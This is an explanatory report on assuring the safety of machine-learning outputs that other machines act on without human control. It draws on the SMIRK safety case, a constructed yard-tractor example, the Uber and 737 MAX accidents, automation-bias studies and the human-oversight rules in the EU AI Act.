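# Safety assurance for machine-learning outputs that other machines act on without human control

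## What the safety case assumes when a person reads the output

Safety assurance means showing that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use and keeping it so while it is in service. Much of its method dates from equipment whose behaviour engineers wrote down rule by rule. With a learned component, engineers instead fit the behaviour to data by machine learning. For instance, they train a camera-based person detector on a large set of labelled images. Sometimes a person reads the component's output and decides what to do. In other systems the output goes straight to a second machine, the consuming system, which acts on it at once. The two machines, with whatever connects, checks or limits them, form a chain. Anyone who wants to run a chain without human control must first find out what the person reading the output contributed.

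A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. A vehicle moving towards a person without braking is in a hazardous state, even if it never hits them. A safeguard is anything, human or technical, that can stop an error from becoming harm, such as a fence, a second sensor or a driver's foot on the brake. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), designers may combine inherently safe elements, active or passive safeguards and predictable human interaction to reach a safe outcome. The person is therefore part of the design, and analysts give that person credit, which is the amount of risk reduction they attribute to a safeguard.

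A safety case sets out engineers' reasons for trusting a system. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) gives a common definition: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a given application and environment. Because a case holds only for that application and environment, a vehicle's safety case for running with an attendant aboard does not cover running empty, even if its software is unchanged. The evidence also covers people. The Ministry wants proof that staff in key roles had the right competence, and confirmation, before a system enters service, that arrangements such as training courses will keep safety at the predicted level.

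Learned components give the people who read their output more to do, because designers cannot write a functional specification for them as they would for a conventional component. The National Academies point out that the training examples are the specification, and that it is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Gaps in the examples cause errors, and so do accidental patterns. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. The Academies conclude that learned perception will never be perfect and that designers must plan for its mistakes, so a person or another system downstream has to catch them.

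### How much control the person has

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes three levels of human involvement. A human in the loop approves or rejects what the system recommends. A human on the loop monitors the system and steps in for exceptions. With the human out of the loop, the system decides and acts alone. For a safety case, it helps to divide systems slightly differently, by what happens if the person does nothing.

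In some systems, a person reads the output and then decides what to do. For example, a cancer-screening model may pass a diagnosis to a clinician, who can weigh it alongside other information and reject it before it has any effect. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which sets out a method for arguing that a learned component is safe, uses this example to show how much the requirements depend on the reader. Developers must record how closely an independent clinician checks the output and take that checking into account when setting acceptable error rates. The same model could therefore be good enough for one hospital's procedure but not for another's.

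In other systems, the machine prepares one action and a person must approve it. If the person does nothing, the action still doesn't happen, but they can only approve or reject what the machine has prepared. A person who knows only what the machine displays can catch few of its errors.

A person who watches and can intervene is less able to stop an error than one who must approve each action, because the machine acts by default. If the person is not paying attention, the error goes through, whereas a machine that requires approval would not act.

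In the remaining systems, a machine acts and nobody can intervene in time to change the result, so every safeguard has to be technical or in place beforehand, like a fence or a speed limit.

One machine can switch between several of these arrangements in a single trip. The Department of Defense gives the example of a ground vehicle that navigates clear roads without oversight, pulls over when it detects a construction crew, and waits for a remote operator to take it through. Its safety case has to cover both modes and the transfer between them.

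### Present, but too late

A label such as "on the loop" describes the role that designers gave the person, but a person may not be able to fill that role in the time available. Once an error becomes visible, the person needs time to notice it, decide what to do and act, and the machine then needs time to respond. The intervention works only if all of this happens before harm becomes unavoidable.

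A driver takes about 0.7 seconds to notice and move when the signal to brake is fully expected, and about 1.5 seconds when something suddenly enters the path. The time varies far more when a driver has handed over the driving task and must take it back. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, reports that a short time budget compromises safety, while a long one lets the driver's alertness drop.

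*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case in which a driver is present throughout and can correct one kind of error but not the other. SMIRK brakes a car automatically to avoid hitting pedestrians, and runs only in a simulator. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When an object is less than four seconds from collision, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. The network must handle at least ten images a second. Further checks reject images unlike the training data and results that make no physical sense. If a detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

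The team identified two hazards and rated each for controllability, which is the chance that the people involved can still avert the harm. They rated controllability high if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, because the driver can brake. Rough arithmetic supports that rating for a driver who is looking at the road. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car covers about 78 metres in four seconds. It travels 29 metres before a surprised driver touches the pedal, and hard braking on dry asphalt takes roughly another 25. That leaves over 20 metres to spare, but a driver who looks up two seconds later does not stop in time.

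Borg and colleagues rate controllability as very low when SMIRK brakes for a pedestrian who is not there, because the driver has no chance to counteract the braking. The driver is effectively a passenger in that case, but is a supervisor with time to act when the same software misses a pedestrian. An analyst therefore has to determine the driver's role separately for each kind of error, since a single label for the whole vehicle will mislead.

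SMIRK's numerical requirements are consistent with this difference. The network may miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, while false detections may not exceed 0.1% per image. The team adapted these limits from earlier work rather than calculating them from the driver's ability to brake, and the two percentages measure different things. Still, a 7% miss rate seems hard to justify in a car with no driver and no other safeguard.

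Reports from real roads provide limited evidence about false alarms. *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes an investigation of about 250,000 Daimler trucks whose emergency brakes may misidentify an object and stop the vehicle unexpectedly. The agency had reviewed 347 reports, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality. The reports are still under examination, and no defect has been established. The manufacturer maintains that the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by five miles per hour. NHTSA does not state whether the detector uses machine learning. The danger it names is to other motorists, and even an alert truck driver can do little to protect them once the brakes are on.

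Drivers can sometimes override unwanted braking, however. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed an inquiry covering 695,000 Tesla cars into slowing for no visible reason under cruise control or the more advanced driver-assistance modes. Complaints typically described a loss of 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds, which is often long enough for a driver to react, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The agency identified no collisions among complaints about some 25,900 vehicles. The drivers' reactions do not fully explain this result, because NHTSA also noted that the cars lost little distance to the traffic behind them, and it did not rule out a defect when it closed the inquiry. Even so, the comparison suggests that whether the person counts as a safeguard depends on the speed and force of the particular action.

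### A yard tractor with an attendant in the cab

A constructed example makes the human share countable. No such tractor exists, and the figures are round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.

The self-driving yard tractor in this example is a short, powerful vehicle that moves trailers around a freight depot. Its learned component, a camera-based person detector, sends a message every 100 milliseconds indicating whether somebody is in the tractor's path. A conventional brake controller, which follows fixed rules, applies the brakes when a message reports a person. On average, a person enters the path once per 100 operating hours. Each such occasion is an encounter, in which the chain from detector to brakes must work correctly to prevent harm. The tolerable rate of striking someone is once in ten million operating hours, which is more than 1,100 years of non-stop driving by a single tractor.

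In the first version, an attendant sits in the cab and stops the tractor in nine of ten cases where the detector misses a person. The second version has no attendant.

A miss here means the detector fails to report the person in time for the brakes to stop the tractor before it hits them. One wrong message is not a miss if a correct one follows 100 milliseconds later and the tractor still has room to stop.

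The attendant watches the yard rather than reading the detector's output. The detector sends ten messages a second, or 3.6 million between one encounter and the next, and a missed person appears among them only as a missing warning. The attendant is valuable because what they see doesn't depend on the camera. Like SMIRK's driver, though, the attendant can do nothing about a false alarm, because the brakes come on within a fraction of a second.

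### The argument for the first version

Ten million operating hours contain 100,000 encounters, and at most one of these may end with a person struck. Since the attendant rescues nine of every ten people whom the detector misses, the detector may miss ten in 100,000, or one in 10,000. Multiplying the three figures gives the tolerable rate:

1/100 encounters per hour × 1/10,000 missed × 1/10 not rescued = 1/10,000,000 per hour

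The safety argument then consists of five claims.

| Claim | Content | Does it depend on the attendant? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A person enters the tractor's path no more than once per 100 operating hours. | No |
| Detection | The detector misses no more than one encounter in 10,000. | The test evidence does not, but the figure does |
| Braking | When the detector reports a person in time, the brake controller stops the tractor before it reaches that person. | No |
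| Rescue | The attendant stops the tractor in at least nine of ten encounters that the detector misses. | Yes, entirely |
| Conditions | The tractor runs only in the light, weather and state of repair for which engineers tested the detector. | Yes: the attendant parks it in fog and cleans the lens |

The calculation leaves out failures of the brakes themselves, which in a real case would take up part of the allowance.

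The rescue claim is that the attendant succeeds in nine out of ten encounters that the detector misses. A success rate from ordinary driving can't be used instead, because low sun that blinds the camera may also blind the attendant. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two safeguards fail for the same reason. Multiplying their separate failure rates then underestimates how often both fail. The nine-in-ten rate is assumed for this example, and evidence is needed to establish how often real attendants succeed.

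Every number in the multiplication depends on the conditions claim, though none of them represents it. Borg and colleagues confined SMIRK to clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, clean sensors and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright rather than sitting or lying on the road. Test results from such conditions prove little about others. In the yard, somebody has to notice when the conditions no longer hold, and an attendant may do this so routinely that nobody records it as a safety function. A machine could in principle do it instead, but the National Academies warn that if the machine relies on learned perception to recognise its own operating limits, it will make errors about those too.

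The attendant's role is hardest to spot in the detection claim. Hawkins and colleagues advise analysts to account for human oversight or fallback when setting safety requirements for the learned component. The component's safety argument then explicitly assumes that those requirements are correct and leaves their justification to the safety case for the whole system. The detector's developers would therefore receive a figure of "one in 10,000" that already includes the attendant's contribution. If the depot later removes the attendant, the detector's test results remain valid, but the figure the developers compare them against is too lenient unless another safeguard makes up for the attendant's contribution.

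The Department of Defense describes the human operator as an independent layer of safety mitigation whose removal shifts responsibility from the user to the designer, developer and tester. When the tractor's cab is empty, the exposure and braking claims can stay in its safety case. But the rescue claim is false, nobody is left to keep the conditions claim true, and the detection claim has a target figure that assumed an attendant would be present. Those three claims must be replaced before the tractor may drive with nobody aboard.

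## List what the human did and how often it worked

The safety argument for the first version of the tractor lists three things the attendant does: stopping the tractor when the detector misses somebody, parking it in fog, and cleaning the lens. Attendants do much more than this, and much of it isn't in any procedure. Before the depot removes the attendant from the cab, its engineers need a list of everything the attendant does for safety, with an estimate of how often each action works.

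### Finding the functions nobody wrote down

Written duties are the easiest to collect but are seldom complete. In March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, lists the four duties that Uber's procedures gave its operators. They had to monitor the road and the system, take control in an emergency, keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and report unusual events.

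The same report describes two human functions besides those four. The software kept the car on mapped routes, but operators had to judge whether the weather was within limits. In practice, operators also had to deal with jaywalkers. The software's designers had made no allowance for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they met such people routinely, and Uber trained operators to look out for them.

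*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) describes a similar problem at fuel depots. Chambers, an engineer at the UK's Health and Safety Laboratory, reviewed safety studies after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield depot. He separates tank operators' control tasks, such as choosing the right tank and ending the filling, from their risk-reduction tasks, such as checking levels and responding to alarms. The same person does both, so a mistake in a control task can start the accident that the risk-reduction tasks should stop. He also found that analysts often worked from their desks and rarely did a task analysis, a step-by-step study of how people do the job.

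For the yard tractor, a search that goes beyond the paperwork could run as follows.

1. Collect every document that gives the attendant something to do, including training material, operating limits and the detector supplier's assumptions.
2. Ride in the cab for several shifts, some of them at night or in bad weather. Note every stop, wait and radio call, and ask the attendant afterwards what prompted it.
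3. Take each hazard and each kind of detector error in turn, and ask how the attendant would notice it and what they would do.
4. Search the logs for stops, late departures and cancelled trips that no rule explains.
5. Have the attendant leave the tractor alone unless a collision is near, and press a button whenever they would normally have acted.

The last step reveals habits that attendants no longer notice and so can't describe in an interview. For each function, the engineers then record what the attendant detects, how they decide and what they do. Chambers calls this completeness test "detect – think – do" and remarks that claims about operators often cover only the detecting.

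| Function | What the attendant does in the yard | Written down? | Claim it supports | Credit in the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over | Stops the tractor when it drives towards somebody the detector has missed | Yes | Rescue | Works 9 times in 10 (assumed) |
| Using context | Sees boots under a trailer and expects someone to step out | No | Rescue | Part of the 9 in 10 |
| Spotting implausible outputs | Sees the tractor pass close to people without slowing, and parks it for inspection | No | Detection | None |
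| Noticing degraded conditions | Parks in fog and cleans the lens | Fog only | Conditions | None, though every other figure depends on it |
| Delaying or softening an action | Lets the shift change clear before setting off, and takes blind corners slowly | No | Exposure and detection | None |
| Reporting near misses | Radios the depot when the tractor stops late | Partly | All five, over time | None |

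In this example, the figure of one encounter per 100 hours also applies to an empty cab, because engineers counted encounters while the tractor kept to its own timetable and speed. They tested the detector under the same conditions. Otherwise, the attendant's waiting and slowing could have undermined the claims about both the encounter rate and the detector, even though these seemed independent of the attendant. If engineers count how often people enter the path while an attendant is holding the tractor back, the count will be too low for an empty cab.

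One person performs all six functions, so the functions tend to fail together. An attendant who is asleep neither stops the tractor nor notices the fog. An analyst therefore can't credit each function with a separate tenfold reduction in risk and multiply them.

### Where the figure of one in ten comes from

The attendant's assumed success rate resembles a convention from chemical and fuel plants, where analysts use layer of protection analysis (LOPA). LOPA multiplies rates and failure probabilities, as the tractor's calculation does. For equipment, the probability of failure depends on the fault rate and on how often technicians test it. Suppose a valve develops a hidden fault once in 20 years on average, and they test it every year. A fault then lasts about half a year before they find it, so the valve fails about 1/20 × 1/2, or one in 40, of the times the plant needs it.

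For a person, analysts put a human error probability in the same place in the calculation. Chambers asks how anyone can tell whether operators still perform as well as the analyst first estimated. A yearly test finds a stuck valve and a repair fixes it, but no comparable procedure restores a person's attention for the next year.

*Control systems*, guidance from the UK's workplace safety regulator (HSE), gives the usual figure for operator failure. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action once in every ten demands. A company that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps reviewing them, may achieve one failure in 100 demands, the lowest rate HSE accepts.

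The alarm must come early enough for the operator to assess it and act. Anyone who claims fewer than one failure in ten must treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety system. For such systems, HSE cites guidance from EEMUA, an association of engineering users. The alarm should be independent of the system that controls the plant, unless that system is itself built to safety standards. It should stand out from other alarms and stay on view while it is active. Operators need training in a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and someone must verify the company's claims about their workload and performance.

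Chambers adds that HSE would give no credit at all if the operator relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm, acts through equipment that another safeguard also uses, or has other demands on their time. The last condition is hard to avoid, because operators responding to a deviation almost always have other tasks as well, according to a consultancy paper, *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011).

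These rules would give the tractor's attendant no credit. When the system misses a person, no alarm sounds, so the attendant has to notice the problem unaided. The attendant's stop button uses the same brakes as the controller, and the radio and the trailer also demand attention. The true rescue rate may still be nine in ten, but a convention about alarms isn't evidence for that figure.

### The pilots Boeing assumed

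Boeing relied on a human response when it assessed the 737 MAX. The aircraft's automatic trim function, MCAS, was conventional software, not machine learning, but it acted without the pilots' approval on the output of a sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the reading was too high during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later.

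NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) sets out four of Boeing's assumptions, which were consistent with federal guidance. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted input and counter it with normal control movements, that this would take no exceptional skill or strength, that they would act immediately to trim away the extra force on the controls, and that they would follow the emergency steps they had memorised. On this basis Boeing rated the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", and the rating determined how strict the design requirements would be.

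Boeing checked the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabilizer the way MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this. In flight, the faulty sensor also shook the captain's control column and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots had to pick out the trim problem from several others. The same fault that required the pilots to intervene also made it harder for them to do so, which is a common-cause failure where one of the safeguards is a person.

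Three crews faced this situation. In October 2018, a Lion Air crew countered several nose-down inputs, noticed that the aircraft was making them itself, and disconnected the trim motor. The captain reconnected it, saw the problem return, disconnected the motor again and flew on with manual trim. On the same aircraft's next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 such inputs over six minutes before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew also appear to have disconnected the motor, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. Flight data suggest that the motor was reconnected shortly before the crash, which killed 157 people.

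NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the crew that landed safely, which it did partly by experimenting with a switch. Three flights are too few to calculate a success rate, and NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports.

The first Lion Air flight also shows how a near-miss report can fail. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the disagreeing instruments and a warning light. The NTSB does not mention him reporting the nose-down trim. The aircraft then took off again with its sensors still disagreeing. Likewise, a report from the tractor's attendant is only useful if it describes what was dangerous and reaches someone who can keep the tractor parked.

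### The operator who looked away in Tempe

In Tempe, the car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. The operator was the main safeguard during the delay, but the car did not alert her when it began.

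Six seconds before impact, the operator looked down towards the centre console, where the NTSB found she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, at 39 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Footage from a camera facing into the car gives a rough measure of her attention. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down at the console. If hazards arise at random moments, an operator who looks down this often will be looking away at the start of about one in three. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had never reprimanded her.

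Records showed a television programme streaming to the operator's account throughout the trip, and Uber's own checks suggest that the problem went beyond her. In less than a year, managers reviewing video from the cars caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, although they checked infrequently and usually only after someone reported a violation. The NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from relying on a machine that usually works.

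Uber had also given the operator more to do. Until the autumn of 2017, a second person rode along to log events, but the company then combined the two jobs so that it could run more cars. Uber also had the carmaker's own emergency braking switch off in autonomous mode, because the carmaker's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. This left no colleague or second braking system to make up for a lapse by the operator.

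### How people perform when the machine is wrong

Experiments can measure how often people catch a machine's errors, if the researchers know which outputs are wrong. Accidents can't show this, because nobody counts the errors that people catch. Several experiments have looked for automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays with suggestions from what they presented as an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the rest. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at all three experience levels graded about 80% of images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25%, and very experienced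 ones 46%.

The experiment had no comparison with unaided reading, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging also reports, so the images with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. The error rate was also unusually high, at three wrong suggestions in every ten, which gave readers more reason to be suspicious than they would have when supervising a system that is nearly always right.

A later pilot study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham compared how ten readers performed with and without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they worked first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. For these cancers, median sensitivity, the share of cancers that a reader finds, was 71% without the tool and 39% with it. With the tool, readers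 also looked at the missed cancers slightly less often and for slightly shorter times, as if they took the absence of a prompt to mean there was little to see.

False prompts had no such effect. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy images that the tool had wrongly marked, compared with 21% without the tool. People may therefore be good at rejecting a machine's false alarms but poor at noticing what it misses, though this study was small.

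The Nottingham figures are close to the evidence the tractor's rescue claim needs, because they measure how often people succeed when the machine has missed something. The readers' failure rate roughly doubled, from 29% to 61%, once the tool was running. Driving is a different task, so the exact ratio won't carry over. Still, if engineers measure how well attendants spot people from an ordinary tractor and use that figure in the safety case, they could considerably overstate how often attendants will spot someone the machine has missed.

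*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small difference by statistical convention. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the researchers' own business school, the combinations often fell short on decisions and showed more promise on creative tasks. They also tended to succeed where people alone outperformed the AI.

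This average measures performance over whole tasks, but the rescue claim concerns only the occasions when the detector has failed, so the average doesn't settle whether an attendant is worth having. The value of human involvement also depends heavily on what the person is allowed to do. A radiologist with the final say can replace a correct suggestion with a wrong answer, but the attendant can add a stop and can't cancel one, so a lapse can't turn a correct detection into a collision.

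Attendants can add risk in other ways. An attendant who restarts the tractor after a stop may overlook a second person in front of it, and one who climbs down to clean the lens is then on foot in the yard. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* explains that process engineers count errors like the first as initiating events, meaning failures that move a system towards a hazardous state. Removing the attendant removes these risks, so a fair inventory records them alongside the attendant's benefits.

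### What people catch that designers did not foresee

The main reason to keep a person is to catch errors that no inventory lists. Learned models are weakest on rare events. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) warns that continued training can make a model overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. An attendant who sees a load slipping from a trailer will stop the tractor even if nobody thought to train a detector for it. Another consultancy paper, *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017), says plant operators are also valuable because they can diagnose a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown.

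Accident records understate how often people prevent accidents, because a prevented crash rarely leads to an investigation. The first Lion Air crew's success appears in the NTSB's account only because the aircraft crashed on its next flight.

The case against relying on people is strongest for sudden, rare failures. At the rates assumed for the yard, the detector misses a person about once in a million operating hours. An attendant who works 2,000 hours a year would see a miss about once every 500 years. Nearly all attendants would finish their careers without making a real rescue, and few people can stay ready for something so rare.

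These two positions mostly concern different rows of the table. Fog, a crowd at shift change or a slipping load can stay in view for minutes, and noticing them is part of ordinary work. When the system misses a pedestrian, the attendant may have two or three seconds to react, after months in which watching made no difference. It is reasonable to expect much more of the attendant in the first group of cases than in the second, even though the safety calculation includes a number for the attendant's contribution only in the second.

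### Putting a number on the attendant

The best evidence would come from the same job at the same site. Chambers lists the alternatives, starting with records from similar work on the site and from other sites, then estimates from methods such as HEART, which adjusts a basic error rate for conditions like time pressure, and finally generic published figures. He warns that even historical records may not be enough. There are hardly any records for the rescue claim, because it would take 30 million operating hours to observe 30 natural misses.

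The engineers therefore have to stage misses. They could move a dummy into the tractor's path, suppress the detector's warning and see whether the attendant stops in time. If the attendants succeed in all of 29 independent trials, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in ten, since 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05. With one failure, they would need 46 trials to make the same claim. With three failures in 30 trials, the observed rate is one in ten, but at the same confidence the true rate could be nearly one in four. Showing a failure rate below one in 100 would take 299 trials without a failure.

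The way engineers stage the trials affects the result as much as the number of trials. Attendants who expect a dummy every hour will watch more closely than they do on an ordinary shift. At a depot with ten attendants, engineers could instead surprise each one once a month and collect 30 results in three months. Some trials should take place in low sun and near the end of a shift, when the camera and the attendant may fail together. Attendants would still know that tests occur, so even careful trials will probably overstate their usual performance slightly.

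The other functions need different evidence. The depot can find out how often attendants recognised fog by comparing its weather records with the hours when tractors were parked. It can also check how many late stops in the vehicle logs led to a radio report. There may be no defensible figure for how often attendants spotted implausible outputs or used context. If so, the calculation should give those functions no credit.

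Giving the attendant no credit is cautious while they are in the cab, because any help they provide is additional to what is claimed in the safety case. Once they leave, engineers who replace only the credited factor of ten will lose all the uncounted help, and their risk calculation will stay the same. Every row of the table, including those without a number, therefore needs either a technical replacement or a reason why the empty tractor doesn't need that help.

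## Find out which rules apply and whether they allow it

The depot's engineers need to know whether the law still requires a person before they design a replacement for anything on the attendant's list. A technically sound tractor can still be unlawful to sell or run with an empty cab. The engineers can usually find out by answering four questions in this order.

1. Is the learned component's output part of a safety function, or of a product that the law regulates?
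2. Does any rule that applies to it require human oversight?
3. Does any rule cap the automation, for instance by excluding systems whose failure could kill?
4. Which technical standard then governs the engineering?

The kind of product determines which laws apply, and choosing a standard matters only if those laws allow the system. A law binds manufacturers and users from the date it applies. A standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it compulsory, although following one is often the easiest way to show compliance. In late 2026, many of the documents on machine-learning components that run without human control are still drafts, so they bind nobody and may change.

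### Safety functions and regulated products

A safety function is something a machine does to keep risk tolerable, such as braking for a person. The tractor's detector is part of one, because a person it misses is left unprotected. If the same camera only counted trailers for the depot's records, its errors would be a nuisance and most of the rules below would not apply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French body that follows European workplace-safety policy, lists "a vision system that detects humans" as an example of safety-relevant AI.

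The rules also depend on where the machine runs. In the European Union, a tractor that never leaves a private yard is regulated as machinery. If it crosses a public road between two parts of the depot, road-vehicle law may apply as well.

The EU's AI Act adds general rules, and its most detailed product duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes remote biometric identification. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, if that product needs an assessment by an outside body. The European Commission's guidelines on this classification were still a draft when Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* described them, so borderline cases remain uncertain.

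The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, but only through the sector's own rules to those in Section B, such as aircraft and motor vehicles. On 27 July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. According to EUROGIP, this should spare manufacturers two separate assessments of the same machine. The Commission must still write matching requirements for high-risk AI into machinery law by 2 August 2028. The Act's oversight duty will therefore not apply directly to the tractor, but machinery law will probably include a similar requirement.

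The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The Commission had proposed to tie their start to whether the supporting tools were ready, but the final text sets fixed dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

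Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, the company that puts it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that will use it, or do both.

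The provider must enable the people in charge of oversight to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

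A safe state is a condition that a system can enter after an error and hold with acceptable risk. For the tractor, this could mean standing still with the brakes on. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent, so a stop button would have to start a longer manoeuvre.

### Whether a chain that nobody can stop in time complies

The tractor's brakes respond within a fraction of a second, and a person the system fails to detect may have two or three seconds before it reaches them. If a high-risk system works at that speed with nobody aboard, it is unclear whether anyone "oversees" it.

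On a strict reading, it fails Article 14, which mentions the ability to override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", because nobody can reverse a missed detection after the collision. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unsigned commentary, stresses that the duty concerns how providers design the system. An organisation cannot comply by writing a procedure for somebody to check the output, because the system itself has to make that check possible. If no design leaves time for a check, a strict reader would conclude that the provider must slow the system down, add a person who has time to act, or keep it off the market.

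On a more permissive reading, oversight means supervising the system over time without checking each output. The law scales oversight to the "level of autonomy", so it presumably allows for some systems that act alone, and the five abilities apply only as far as they are appropriate. Recital 73 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces, supports this reading. It mentions both built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override, such as a speed limit on the tractor, and responsiveness to the human operator. Recitals help lawyers interpret a law but create no duties of their own.

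Article 14 also has a special rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, for example in law enforcement, users may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified it. This suggests that the article doesn't require a person to verify every high-risk output before it is acted on, because a special rule would then make little sense.

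The permissive reading therefore fits the text better. Someone monitoring the depot's tractors remotely could provide effective oversight by parking one that keeps passing close to people, even though they would be too slow to save a person directly in front of it. But even under this reading, systems that nobody monitors and nobody can halt have no oversight "during the period in which they are in use", however thoroughly engineers tested them beforehand. No enforcement decision has addressed either reading, since the duty does not yet apply.

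*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the Act's reliance on human oversight and argues that there is no evidence it works. That goes too far, because the first Lion Air crew did land safely. But the mammography studies suggest that oversight can be weakest when the machine is wrong. Article 14 requires only that people can stay aware of automation bias, and it doesn't require any test of how many errors they catch.

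A remote supervisor may satisfy Article 14 without reducing how often the tractor hits someone the detector has missed. The engineers should therefore record the supervisor as a legal requirement, and credit the role in the safety calculation only for hazards that develop slowly enough for a remote person to stop them.

### Robustness and feedback loops under Article 15

Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it applies from the same dates as Article 14. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by its interaction with people or other systems. Under the article, ways to do this include backup systems and fail-safe plans.

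For a chain, this duty may prove more useful than human oversight, because nobody has to be present to fulfil it. For example, if the detector stops sending messages, the brake controller must not treat the silence as an empty path. That is an error in the interaction between two systems, and a fixed rule can deal with it by stopping the tractor when no valid message has arrived for a set time.

Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose the depot retrains its detector every month on images that the detector has labelled. If it missed somebody in a dark coat, that person would be labelled as background in the training set, and the next version would be more likely to miss similar people. An attendant might have corrected the label, but nobody is in the tractor to do so. The provider of a system that continues to learn must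 eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take measures against any loop that remains.

The wording covers systems that continue to learn after they are on the market or in service. A detector that engineers freeze before sale falls outside it, even if the detector's output still affects its next input, as when the tractor brakes and the camera's view changes. Engineers have to test for that effect anyway, because the general duty of robustness isn't limited to systems that continue to learn.

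### European machinery law from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the new regulation, an independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. Manufacturers cannot certify these components alone. The same rule applies to such a system built into a machine, but it does not extend to the rest of the machine.

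The phrase leaves open whether a frozen detector counts. Its behaviour evolved through training instead of being programmed, but it no longer changes once the machine is working in the yard. A manufacturer who wrongly assumes that a frozen detector is exempt would have sold machines without a compulsory assessment. It is safer to ask an assessment body early, while the design can still change.

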